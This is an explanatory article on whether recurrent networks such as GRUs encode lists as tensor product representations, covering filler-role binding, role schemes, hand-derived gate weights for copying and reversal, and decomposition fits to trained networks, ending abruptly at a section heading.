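# Do Recurrent Neural Networks Implement Symbolic Structure? Tensor Product Representations in Hidden States and Weights

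## Recurrent networks, fillers and roles, and what "implement" can mean

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. After each element, it updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which it carries to the next step. In a small network, this vector has a few dozen continuous values, any of which can change at every step, and no separate cell for a symbol such as "the second digit". Yet small recurrent networks learn to copy a list, reverse it, or shuffle it by a fixed rule, tasks that depend on which elements appeared and where.

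One hypothesis, from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, is that a recurrent network's hidden state encodes a list as a tensor product representation (TPR), a sum with one term for each element. Each term is the tensor product of a vector for the element (the filler) and a vector for its position (the role). McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested this hypothesis on trained networks in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. The word "implement" in their title can cover at least three claims, which need different evidence.

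### Encoders, decoders and the gated recurrent unit

Most of the experiments use two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the list from left to right. The decoder starts from the encoder's last hidden state and produces the output one element at a time. In the basic design, the decoder receives nothing else from the encoder, so this one vector, the encoding E, must contain all the information about the list that the decoder needs.

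McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten such pairs to reverse lists of one to six letters, with a hidden state of 64 numbers. The training set held 50,000 of the roughly 321 million possible lists. All ten networks then correctly reversed every one of 5,000 unseen lists. A network that had only memorised the training lists could not do this, so E must record letters and places in some general way, though this result does not show which.

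The recurrent unit in these networks is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Four equations describe one step of it, here without bias terms, as in the simplified version that Yedetore and Kim, in *Implicit mechanisms for symbol manipulation in RNNs*, use:

```
z_t = σ(W_iz x_t + W_hz h_(t-1))
g_t = σ(W_ig x_t + W_hg h_(t-1))
n_t = tanh(W_in x_t + g_t * (W_hn h_(t-1)))
h_t = (1 - z_t) * n_t + z_t * h_(t-1)
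```

Here x_t is the vector for the current input, h_(t-1) is the old hidden state, and h_t is the new one. Each W is a matrix of learned weights. σ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from -1 to 1, and the asterisk denotes element-by-element multiplication of two vectors. n_t is a candidate for the new state. The reset gate g_t (usually written r_t, but r will stand for roles) controls how much the old state contributes to that candidate.

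The update gate z_t, which matters most for what follows, sets how much of the old state survives in each dimension. Suppose one dimension of the old state holds 0.5, the candidate value is -1 and the gate is 0.9. The new value is then 0.1 × (-1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, so most of the old content stays. A gate near 0 would instead replace most of it with the candidate value. Some papers and software libraries swap z and 1 - z, which reverses the meaning of every gate value.

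### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The question of whether vectors can function as symbols is older than the GRU. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Classical models of the mind operate on symbolic expressions that have parts and a syntax. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist models do not require such representations, and so leave a basic fact about thought unexplained.

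Systematicity is the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example of a person who understands "dogs chase cats" and can also understand "cats chase dogs". A classical system has this property automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts using the same rules.

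Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network might behave systematically by implementing a classical architecture. Connectionism would then describe the underlying machinery, while the theory of the mind stayed classical. So connectionists had to explain systematicity "without merely implementing a so-called classical architecture", as *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) puts it.

*Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) had already described a way to represent structure in vectors. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) developed the method at length and traced the project to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. It remained disputed whether the method met both demands. *On being systematically connectionist* lists it among several models proposed as answers, but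 says it is generally unclear whether they succeed as answers.

Smolensky's 1990 proposal was a design for building structured representations by hand. He doubted that the learning methods of the day could find such representations for language, and added that even if learning did succeed, someone would still have to explain how the resulting representation worked. The experiments on trained GRUs test whether his design provides that explanation.

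### Binding and unbinding

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to give each word a vector and add the vectors. For "cats chase dogs" this gives cats + chase + dogs. Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" gets the same vector. Lists have the same problem. If the digit 3 has the vector f_3 = (1, 2) and the digit 7 has the vector f_7 = (3, 1), the lists [3, 7] and [7, 3] both sum to (4, 3).

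An obvious fix is to reserve separate units for each position. Smolensky's example is NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a window of seven letters, and each position had its own pool of units. Smolensky compared these pools to registers in a computer and thought them a poor fit for networks whose strength is spreading information over many units. This design allows distributed codes for the elements but not for their positions.

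A tensor product representation gives positions vectors of their own. To bind a filler to a role, take their tensor product, which for two vectors is the outer product: a matrix in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the filler times the b-th number of the role. The representation of the whole list is the sum of these matrices:

```
T = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i
```

Let the role "first" be r_1 = (1, 0) and the role "second" be r_2 = (1, 1). The list [3, 7] then becomes

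```
f_3 ⊗ r_1   +   f_7 ⊗ r_2   =     T

  [1 0]           [3 3]         [4 3]
  [2 0]     +     [1 1]    =    [3 1]
```

The reversed list [7, 3] gives [[4, 1], [3, 2]]. Both matrices have the plain sum, (4, 3), as their first column because both role vectors begin with a 1. Only the second column differs between the two orders.

Getting a filler back out is called unbinding, and it takes one multiplication. For each role one needs a dual vector, whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. Here the duals are u_1 = (1, -1) and u_2 = (0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by them gives

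```
T u_1 = (4 - 3, 3 - 1) = (1, 2) = f_3
T u_2 = (3, 1)         = f_7
```

The multiplication recovers both digits exactly, although no entry of T belongs to only one of them. This works because multiplying T by u_j gives the sum of f_i (r_i · u_j) over all elements, and every dot product in that sum is zero except the one for role j.

This works if every role has a dual vector, which is true when the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's lecture slides on the 1990 paper, also gives a stricter condition, orthonormality. Orthonormal roles have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so each role is its own dual. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the list [3, 7] becomes [[1, 3], [2, 1]], whose columns are the two fillers, so the register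 design is a special case of this one.

Requiring independent roles limits the length of a list, because a two-dimensional space has room for only two. If we add a third position with r_3 = (0, 1), which equals r_2 - r_1, then multiplying the representation of [3, 7, 6] by u_1 returns f_3 - f_6 instead of f_3, so the fillers interfere. Smolensky called this graceful saturation, because a longer list blurs the recovered fillers rather than erasing them. When fillers come from a small known set, such as the ten digits, a blurred vector may still be closest to the right one, so unbinding can stay accurate in practice without full independence.

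### What the affine map changes

A GRU's hidden state is a vector of some fixed length, whereas T is a matrix whose size depends on the sizes of the filler and role vectors. The experiments therefore use a linearly transformed TPR,

```
E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b
```

where W first strings the matrix out into a vector and then multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. With the b, mathematicians would call this an affine map.

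W is needed partly to match the size of the hidden state. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues used fillers and roles of 20 numbers each, which makes a matrix of 400 entries, and W compressed it to the 64 numbers of the hidden state. Without W, a hidden state of 127 numbers would force either the fillers or the roles to be single numbers, because 127 is prime. But a map from 400 numbers to 64 cannot preserve every difference, so the algebra no longer guarantees that the fillers can be recovered, and whether they can must be measured.

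The map also means that the hypothesis doesn't depend on a particular set of coordinates. If A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the pair CA has the code (3, 1) and BA has the code (2, 1). Replacing the two numbers with their sum plus 10 and their difference turns these codes into (14, 2) and (13, 1). The letters and their positions are now hard to recognize, but changing the first letter from C to B subtracts (1, 1) whatever the second letter is. There is no reason to expect training to produce the original coordinates, and a later layer can undo the mixing with one matrix.

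Regularities of this kind survive every choice of W and b, and they make the hypothesis risky in the good sense. If roles count positions from the left, then the encodings must satisfy

```
E(Q M Z) - E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)
```

because the terms for Q in first place and S in second place cancel. An arbitrary function from lists to vectors would not obey this.

The affine map weakens the hypothesis, however. There are many other schemes for representing structure in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, which compress each binding to the size of a single filler. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major ones are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR, so a good fit supports the whole family but doesn't show which scheme the network uses.

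The other weakness concerns binding. If the filler vectors are linearly independent and so are the role vectors, W can send each filler-role pair to any vector, and the formula requires only that E be a sum with one vector per pair. The codes for "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" could then have nothing in common. Such a code is sensitive to order, but it treats every pair as an atom, so the codes for some pairs could not be used to work out the others. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a fit can degenerate in this way. Ruling this out requires fitting the vectors without certain pairs and testing whether the formula still predicts the encodings of lists that contain them.

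### Role schemes

The formula leaves open what the roles are. "Second from the left" and "third from the right" can describe the same digit, and a network might use either, or both, or something else. A role scheme is a rule that gives a role to every element of an input. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues compared six of them. For the list 3, 1, 1, 6 they assign these roles, counting from zero:

| Digit | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag-of-words |
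|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | (0, 3) | #_1 | L | r_0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | 3_1 | RLL | r_0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1_6 | RLR | r_0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | 1_# | RR | r_0 |

A bidirectional role pairs an element's position from the left with its position from the right, both counted from zero. It therefore depends on the length of the list: the second digit has the role (1, 2) in a list of four and (1, 4) in a list of six. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify a position by its neighbours, with # marking the edge of the list. Tree roles give the path of left and right branches from the root of a tree to the element, so they require a rule for building a tree over the list. The bag-of-words scheme gives every element the same role, so it records which digits occur and how often, but not their order. This makes it the natural null hypothesis.

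All of these treat roles as separate labels with separate vectors. In a recursive role scheme, each role vector is instead the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, so a network that works step by step can easily produce the next role.

The bidirectional scheme includes both one-directional schemes as special cases. For example, if (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) have the same vector, and likewise for every other left-hand count, the bidirectional TPR is equivalent to a left-to-right TPR. In principle, the bidirectional scheme can therefore never do worse than either one-directional scheme, so its success alone does not show that a network keeps track of both ends of the list. The failure of a one-directional scheme is more informative. Having more roles does not guarantee a better fit, however. For letter lists of up to six elements, there are 21 bidirectional roles and 729 Wickelroles, but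 the Wickelroles fitted worse on copying, reversing and interleaving in the 2026 experiments.

### Three claims under one verb

In its weakest sense, "implement" means that the hidden states have TPR form. This is a claim about a set of vectors, and it can be tested by fitting. The researcher builds a decomposition model, which is an explicit TPR with adjustable filler and role vectors, and tunes it until its outputs are as close as possible to the real encodings. These outputs are then fed into the network's own decoder in place of E, with no further training. The substitution accuracy is the share of test lists that the decoder still outputs correctly. This is a better test than distance alone, since a small error in the wrong direction could ruin the output and a large one elsewhere might not matter.

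A stronger reading is that the network's later computation relies on this form. Then changing one term of the sum should change the matching part of the output and leave the rest alone. We can test this by giving W X C to a network that reverses lists, then editing its hidden state by subtracting the fitted term for C in third place and adding the one for D in third place. If the decoder relies on the terms, it should produce D X W instead of C X W. This test is not wholly independent of the fitting. Where the fit is nearly perfect, the edited state is close to the one the encoder would have built for W X D, so a decoder that handles the real state will probably handle the edited one too. Edits give the strongest evidence where the fit is good but imperfect, or where they create states that the fitting never covered.

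On the strongest reading, the trained weight matrices themselves bind each new element to a role, move earlier elements to new roles where the task requires it, and unbind them for output. High scores on the other two tests would not establish this. If an encoder were just a lookup table with one stored vector per list, and those vectors were perfect TPRs, every substitution and edit would succeed even though the encoder contained no binding operation. A GRU is not a lookup table, but its equations also contain no outer product of two vectors, only products with fixed matrices and elementwise products, so any binding must be indirect. Testing for it requires examining the weights. One method is weight substitution, which replaces a trained matrix with one built from the hypothesis and checks whether the network still works. Yedetore and Kim did this with W_hz, the matrix through which the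 old state affects the update gate.

Researchers do not always say which sense of "implement" they mean. The 2018 paper uses the word in its title, but its experiments concern the form of the vectors. McCoy and colleagues were more explicit in 2026. They argued that the vectors have tensor product form and that the network relies on it, but said they were not claiming that networks actually compute tensor products. They compared themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

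Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense of "implement" is more demanding than any of these readings alone. For a network to implement a classical architecture, its processing would have to carry out the symbolic operations as well as store their results. McCoy and colleagues do not think that their networks qualify. The fits and edits usually work but not always, and they take this as a sign that the networks are only approximately symbolic, a position they call limitivism and trace to Smolensky. How close an approximation must be to count as implementation is partly a philosophical question, which Griffiths and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Better tools for looking inside networks will not settle it without an account of when one kind of system implements another.

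## How a gated network could carry out filler and role operations

To compute with fillers and roles, a network must find a role for each new element, bind the element to that role, and add the result to the sum of bindings in its state without corrupting the earlier ones. A GRU has only fixed matrices, elementwise products and two squashing functions to do this with. Working out by hand which weights would suffice gives a specific pattern to look for in trained networks, but it cannot show that training produces that pattern.

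### Roles generated by a matrix

In the recursive role schemes of Yedetore and Kim, the roles counted from the left are v, Lv, L²v and so on, where v is a vector and L a fixed matrix. Counted from the right, the last element has the role w, the one before it Rw, and the one before that R²w. Yedetore and Kim combine the two directions either by adding or by multiplying. For the list 3, 7, 6 this gives:

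| Recursive scheme | 3 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | v | Lv | L²v |
| From the right | R²w | Rw | w |
| Summed | v + R²w | Lv + Rw | L²v + w |
| Multiplied | uR² | LuR | L²u |

In the multiplied scheme, u has to be a matrix because L multiplies it from the left once for every earlier element, and R multiplies it from the right once for every later element.

When a new element arrives, the existing roles counted from the right change, while those counted from the left stay the same. In the multiplied scheme, one more multiplication by R updates all the existing roles. In the summed scheme, the network would have to apply R only to the w part of each role, which is simple if the w and v parts occupy separate dimensions.

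Recursion restricts a left-to-right scheme only when there are more roles than dimensions. If the roles are linearly independent, some matrix always takes r_1 to r_2, r_2 to r_3 and so on, because a linear map can send independent vectors anywhere. Recursion always adds a prediction about longer lists, because v and L determine a role for the seventh position even if no list in the data had more than six elements.

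Earlier recursive roles required many more units. In *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky built the role of each position in a binary tree by repeatedly taking tensor products of two basic vectors, one for "left child" and one for "right child". Each extra level doubled the size of the role, so a tree of depth 4 with three numbers per symbol took 93 units. Microsoft's *RM Roles* project instead used matrices to generate a child's role from its parent's without increasing its size, as L and R do for lists.

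### Reversal as a push onto a stack

Yedetore and Kim's hypothesis for reversal is a single update:

```
h_i = P(h_(i-1)) + x_i ⊗ r_1        where P(f ⊗ r_k) = f ⊗ r_(k+1)
```

P moves every filler from its role to the next one, which frees r_1 for the new element. Starting from an empty state and reading 3, 7, 6, the network would go through these states:

```
h_1 = 3 ⊗ r_1
h_2 = 3 ⊗ r_2 + 7 ⊗ r_1
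h_3 = 3 ⊗ r_3 + 7 ⊗ r_2 + 6 ⊗ r_1
```

These are right-to-left roles, with r_1 = w and r_2 = Rw, so P multiplies every role by R. The update is also a push onto a stack, a data structure in which each new item goes on top of the older ones. Smolensky proved in 1990 that a push is an affine map on tensor product representations if the roles are linearly independent. The opposite operation, a pop, is a linear map that removes the top item and moves every other filler one role back.

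A decoder can therefore reverse the list by repeating two fixed operations. It unbinds r_1 and outputs the result, then pops. Starting from h_3, it outputs 6, 7, 3. Smolensky's proof assumed infinitely many roles. In a finite network the last role has no successor, so P has to discard any filler bound to it.

None of these operations needs a gate, because each is linear or affine in the old state and the input. A recurrent network with one matrix for its old state and one for its input could carry them all out, though its squashing function would distort the results. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) uses the same stack analogy for networks whose activity moves across the hidden state as a wave, which keeps new inputs from overwriting old ones.

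### Copying and the next free role

For copying, Yedetore and Kim propose that old elements stay where they are and each new one takes the next free role:

```
h_i = h_(i-1) + x_i ⊗ S(h_(i-1))
```

The final state for 3, 7, 6 is then 3 ⊗ r_1 + 7 ⊗ r_2 + 6 ⊗ r_3, and the decoder that read out the reversed list now gives 3, 7, 6. This requires S to return r_1 for an empty state, r_2 for a state with one element, and so on, whatever the elements are.

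S looks as if it must count. In fact an affine map is enough, and the derivation is short. Suppose there is a vector q whose dot product with every filler is 1. Multiplying the state by q then replaces each filler with the number 1 and leaves the sum of the roles in use:

```
q · Σ f_k ⊗ r_k  =  r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_m
```

Now take a matrix A that sends each role to the difference between the next role and itself, A r_k = r_(k+1) - r_k, and add r_1 as a bias. The sum telescopes, because every role except the last cancels:

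```
A(r_1 + ... + r_m) + r_1
   = (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) + ... + (r_(m+1) - r_m) + r_1
   = r_(m+1)
```

When the state is empty, only the bias remains, and it equals r_1, as it should. With recursive roles, A is L minus the identity matrix, and the bias is v.

The fillers used earlier, (1, 2) for the digit 3 and (3, 1) for 7, show how this works in numbers. The vector q = (0.2, 0.4) gives 1 on both of them, and it also does so for the digit 6 if its filler is (5, 0). With three one-hot roles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the state after 3 and 7 is

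```
T = [1 3 0]        q T = (1, 1, 0)
    [2 1 0]
```

A turns (1, 1, 0) into (-1, 0, 1), and adding r_1 gives (0, 0, 1), the third role.

Not every set of fillers has such a q. If one digit had the filler (1, 2) and another had (-1, -2), any q that gives 1 on the first would give -1 on the second. After reading these two digits in that order, S would return 2r_2 - r_3 instead of r_3. A suitable q always exists if the fillers are linearly independent, or if they all have the same nonzero value in one position.

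Although S is affine, the copying update as a whole is not, because it multiplies the new filler by a role that depends on the state. In reversal the new element always gets the same role, so a fixed matrix can do the binding. Smolensky's own design for binding variable fillers to variable roles used special units that multiply a filler unit's activity by a role unit's, whereas a GRU has only its gates.

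### Where the operations fit in a GRU

The gates can nonetheless do the job. The tensor product of a filler and a role contains every product of a number from one with a number from the other. The same list of products results from writing out the filler once for every entry of the role, stretching the role to match, and multiplying the two long vectors element by element:

```
filler (5, 0), repeated:       (5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0)
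role (0, 0, 1), stretched:     (0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1)
elementwise product:           (0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0)
```

In the GRU, the new state contains the term (1 - z) * n, so binding happens if the candidate n holds the repeated filler and 1 - z holds the stretched role. The remaining term, z * h, is the reason why the roles should be one-hot. If an entry of the role were 0.5, the gate would also wipe out half of whatever the old state held there. With one-hot roles, 1 - z is 1 in the free slot and 0 elsewhere, so the old state (1, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0) becomes (1, 2 | 3, 1 | 5, 0) exactly. (A real GRU would need these fillers scaled down, since tanh keeps the candidate between -1 and 1.)

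This mechanism is more restrictive than the affine map. A gate acts on each dimension separately, so the mechanism works only if each dimension belongs to one slot. Yedetore and Kim note that one-hot roles put the fillers in axis-aligned subspaces. The coordinates within a slot can still be mixed in any way, since all its dimensions share one gate value.

It remains to make the update gate compute S. Let s_k be q times the contents of slot k, which is 1 if the slot is full and 0 if it is empty, and set s_0 to 1. The free slot is the one where s_(k-1) is 1 and s_k is 0, so in slot k the gate should be

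```
z = σ( c (1 + 2 s_k - 2 s_(k-1)) )
```

with c a large positive number. In the free slot the argument is -c and the gate closes to nearly 0, which lets the candidate in. Elsewhere the argument is +c and the old contents stay. Written as a matrix for three slots, where Q is a block in which every row is q, this requires

```
              [  Q   0   0 ]
W_hz  =  2c × [ -Q   Q   0 ]
              [  0  -Q   Q ]
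```

together with a constant term of -c for the first slot and +c for the others. The simplified GRU equations have no bias to supply that constant, but W_iz can do so by sending every input to the same vector. W_hn can be zero, because nothing in the candidate depends on the old state. So if a GRU copies in this way, the structure should be in W_hz. Its rows should be identical within each slot, and its rank can be no higher than the number of positions. Yedetore and Kim state the core of this hypothesis in one line, that W_hz plays the role of S, and their weight experiment tests it.

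Reversal puts the structure elsewhere. The term z * h can keep or fade a number but cannot move it to another dimension. If W_hn were zero, the new value in each dimension would always lie between its own old value and a number fixed by the current input, so an arbitrary digit could not pass intact from one slot to the next. The shift therefore has to go through the candidate state, with z near 0 everywhere and

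```
         [ 0  0  0 ]
W_hn  =  [ I  0  0 ]
         [ 0  I  0 ]
```

Each I is an identity matrix that copies one slot into the next, while W_in writes the new digit into the first slot. The reset gate g should stay near 1 throughout. According to PyTorch's *GRU* documentation, PyTorch applies this gate after multiplying by W_hn, whereas the original GRU applied it before. The order makes no difference if the gate stays at 1.

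These matrices were derived mathematically, without using a trained network, and a GRU could solve either task with weights that don't resemble them.

### What sigmoid and tanh distort

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. With c = 10, a full slot keeps 99.995% of its contents at each step, so the loss is negligible for short lists. With c = 3, it keeps about 95%, so after five more elements only 78% of the first digit is left, and each later digit has leaked a little into the first digit's slot. A decoder may still pick the right digit, but the state is no longer exactly the sum of the intended bindings.

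Tanh does almost no harm in copying, because each digit passes through it only once, on entry, and the filler is the output. In reversal, the old digits pass through tanh again at every shift. A value of 0.5 shrinks to 0.46, then 0.43, and after five shifts it is 0.37. Large values shrink faster than small ones, so the filler changes direction as well as length.

The network could keep all values small, where tanh is nearly linear, or use larger weights and a code of values near -1 and 1, which tanh restores at each step. If it does neither, each slot still holds a vector that depends only on the digit and its position, so the state is still a sum with one vector per digit-position pair. But the vectors for "7 in first place" and "7 in fifth place" no longer share a filler in any simple way. This is a mild form of the degenerate case in which every pair is an atom.

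### Each task has more than one solution

A GRU can also copy with right-to-left roles. The encoder pushes each element as it would for reversal, but the decoder starts from the oldest element instead of the newest. If all lists have the same length, the oldest element always ends up in the same slot, so the decoder can read that slot repeatedly, shifting the elements between reads. If lengths vary, the decoder must first find the last occupied role, r_m. It can do this by applying a matrix that keeps r_1 and sends every other r_k to r_k - r_(k-1), since the sum of the used roles then telescopes to r_m.

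Conversely, for reversal, an encoder can leave the digits in fixed slots and a decoder can read them backwards. The predictions about weights therefore depend on the role scheme as well as the task. Finding no trace of S in a copying network's W_hz would be evidence against copying with left-to-right slots, but not against fillers and roles in general.

### Bounded stacks in recurrent networks

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) also used hand-built weights of this kind in a formal proof. Their paper, *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studies strings of correctly nested brackets, with k types of bracket and at most m open at once. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a network must store the open brackets in order, which requires a stack of depth m.

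Hewitt and colleagues' construction for a simple recurrent network, which has no gates, shifts the contents of its slots. An opening bracket requires a push and a closing bracket a pop, but the network applies the same matrix to its old state for both. They therefore gave the network two copies of the stack space. The matrix computes the result of a push in one copy and the result of a pop in the other. The input then adds a large negative number to the entries of the copy that isn't needed, and the sigmoid turns those entries into zeros.

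The proof uses fixed slots for the LSTM, an older gated network with separate gates for keeping, writing and output. The candidate contains the new bracket in all m slots, and the input gate opens only the first free one. The matrix from the old state to the candidate is zero, so the old state affects where the bracket goes only through the gates. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a blog post on the proof, gives an informal version of the input-gate matrix. For most slots, this matrix has +1 for the previous slot and -1 for the slot itself, the same pattern that A gives in the copying derivation.

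These stacks need little memory. With an efficient code for the brackets, the LSTM needs 3m⌈log k⌉ - m hidden units, where log is the base-2 logarithm, and the simple network needs twice as many. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, the LSTM needs 150 units, while a construction with a separate unit for every possible stack would need about 10^20. No method could do much better than the LSTM, because there are k^m full stacks to tell apart and d units with p bits each have only 2^(dp) states, so d must be at least m log k / p.

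Hewitt and colleagues remove the leakage by assuming that sigmoid and tanh exactly equal their limits for large enough inputs, as they do in practice when a computer rounds the result. Their theorems do not cover the GRU. A GRU can still push, since it needs only to lower z in the free slot, and it can erase with z near 0 and a candidate of 0. But it has no output gate to hide all but the top of the stack, so its gates would have to find the top from the full state, as S does.

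### From possible weights to learned weights

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, on up to 128 bracket types and nesting depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million training tokens, the networks closed brackets with an error below 1 in 10,000, even in strings longer than any in training. For the larger languages, the training data had covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks had not just memorised each one. They probably learned some stack-like code, but the experiment measured outputs, not weights, so it does not show whether they use the hand-built mechanism or another that works as well.

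Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, directly compared a theoretical construction with learned weights. They trained simple recurrent networks without gates on tasks such as repeatedly reproducing a fixed-length sequence. In their theoretical solution, every slot passes its contents to the slot before it at each step, and the first slot's contents move to the last. The matrix for this shift has characteristic eigenvalues. With eight slots, for example, eight shifts return everything to its starting place, so the eigenvalues must be eighth roots of 1, spaced 45 degrees apart in the complex plane.

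In networks with 128 hidden units and no penalty on large weights, the angles of the learned eigenvalues matched the prediction with an average error of 0.0005, and accuracy was 100%. Matching angles do not prove that two matrices do the same thing, so Karuvally and colleagues also rewrote the learned matrix in coordinates based on the slots, which made the shift visible. They warn that this step is sensitive to small errors and can fail even when the eigenvalues agree.

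The result changed when the networks had no spare dimensions. The theoretical solution needs exactly 64 dimensions to repeat the sequence. Networks with 64 hidden units still reached 97% accuracy, but their weight matrix had a lower rank than the shift requires, so they stored the sequence in some other way. The trade-off is different for a GRU with 64 units that handles six letters, and the GRU also has gates, so we can't assume either result applies to it without examining its states and weights.

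## Fitting fillers and roles to hidden states in list tasks

The most direct evidence on whether hidden states have tensor product form comes from trying to reproduce them with a formula. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues built the Tensor Product Decomposition Network, a model that can output only tensor product representations, and fitted it to the encodings of trained networks. The 2026 paper uses the same method under the name DISCOVER.

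### How the fit works

The researcher first picks a role scheme. The decomposition model then starts with random numbers for the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. Training adjusts them to minimise the squared distance from the real encodings over all training lists S:

```
loss = Σ_S | E(S) - W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) - b |²
```

The trained network stays frozen, and its encoder merely supplies the targets E(S).

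The decomposition model takes in the whole list at once and adds terms whose order doesn't matter, using no gates or squashing functions. If the fit succeeds, a single equation approximates the hidden state that the recurrent network computes through up to six nonlinear updates.

Researchers score the fit by substitution accuracy on lists that the decomposition model did not see in training. A list counts as correct only if the network's own decoder gets every element right, so the measure is strict. If errors on different digits were independent, a score of 0.87 on lists that average 5.2 digits would require about 97% accuracy per digit. A score of 0.11 would still mean about 65% per digit, so a scheme can score low and still capture much of the code.

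A high score is unlikely to be accidental, but a low score is hard to interpret because the loss penalises errors in every direction of the space equally. The model may have matched directions that the decoder ignores at the expense of those it uses.

### Four tasks on digit lists

For the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 different lists of one to six digits and used 40,000 for training, 5,000 for development and 5,000 for testing. The encoder and decoder were GRUs with a hidden state of 60 numbers. The decoder received only its own previous state, not the digits it had already produced, and the researchers told it when to stop. They trained five networks per task, each from different random weights.

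Besides copying and reversing, the tasks included sorting the digits into ascending order and interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the two ends, so that 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 becomes 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. The networks performed all four tasks almost perfectly. The substitution accuracies, averaged over the five networks, were:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag-of-words |
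|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The zeros for bag-of-words are expected, because six different digits have 720 possible orders and the encoding gives the decoder no information about which one is correct.

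The hand-built solutions left open whether reversing networks store the digits as on a stack, with right-to-left roles, or in fixed slots, with left-to-right roles. When fitted to the networks' final states, the right-to-left scheme scored 0.99 and the left-to-right scheme scored 0.06. Exact fixed slots would have given the left-to-right scheme a perfect score. The final states therefore look like those of a stack, regardless of the weights that produce them.

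Sorting differs from the other tasks because its output depends only on which digits occur and how often. Here the bag-of-words scheme did nearly as well as any other. McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks may learn structured codes only when the task requires them.

However, no scheme fully described the sorting networks. They sorted every test list correctly, but the best fit scored only 0.92. One possible reason is that a bag-of-words sum adds the same vector for every 3 in a list, while a network with squashing functions need not count in equal steps. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the task with letters in 2026, they added a scheme in which each letter's role is its place in alphabetical order, but the best fit to the GRUs was still only 0.935. The researchers suggest that the sorting networks may only approximate tensor product structure, or may use roles that nobody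 has tried.

### Copying and the length of the list

Left-to-right roles would fit the hand-built copying mechanism perfectly, because old digits stay in their slots. The trained networks scored 0.87 with those roles and 0.99 with bidirectional ones. McCoy and colleagues call the networks' roles mildly bidirectional. The second digit has the roles (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) in lists of four, five and six digits. These roles can share one vector without much loss, but they are not quite the same.

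A leaky gate could produce this pattern. The first digit of a six-digit list would fade five times and the first digit of a three-digit list only twice. A digit's vector would then depend on its position and on the number of digits after it, which is what a bidirectional role records. We cannot tell from the fit whether a leaky gate is the actual cause.

The bidirectional scheme is also weaker than its name suggests. Because each role depends on the length of the list, lists of different lengths have no roles in common. A bidirectional fit is therefore six left-to-right fits, one for each length, which share their filler vectors, W and b. The identity for left-to-right roles, in which E(Q M Z) - E(Q S) + E(V S) equals E(V M Z), need not hold for such a code, because it mixes lists of two and three letters. Only the version for lists of equal length must hold:

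```
E(Q M Z) - E(Q S Z) + E(V S Z) = E(V M Z)
```

A near-perfect fit with bidirectional roles gives little evidence about how the code for a three-item list relates to the code for a four-item list.

Single-digit lists are rare in training, since only ten exist and so at most ten of the 50,000 lists had one digit. In *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, a web page where readers can try out one of the copying networks, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues report that the network fails on most single-digit lists, although it copies over 99% of the test lists. They suggest that bidirectional roles could explain this, because a lone digit would then have a role that occurs only in single-digit lists, and the network has had almost no practice with it. Under pure left-to-right roles the failure would be odd, since the digit would have the role "first", which occurs in every list.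 A simpler explanation is that networks often handle unfamiliar inputs badly, whatever code they use.

### The decoder largely fixes the roles

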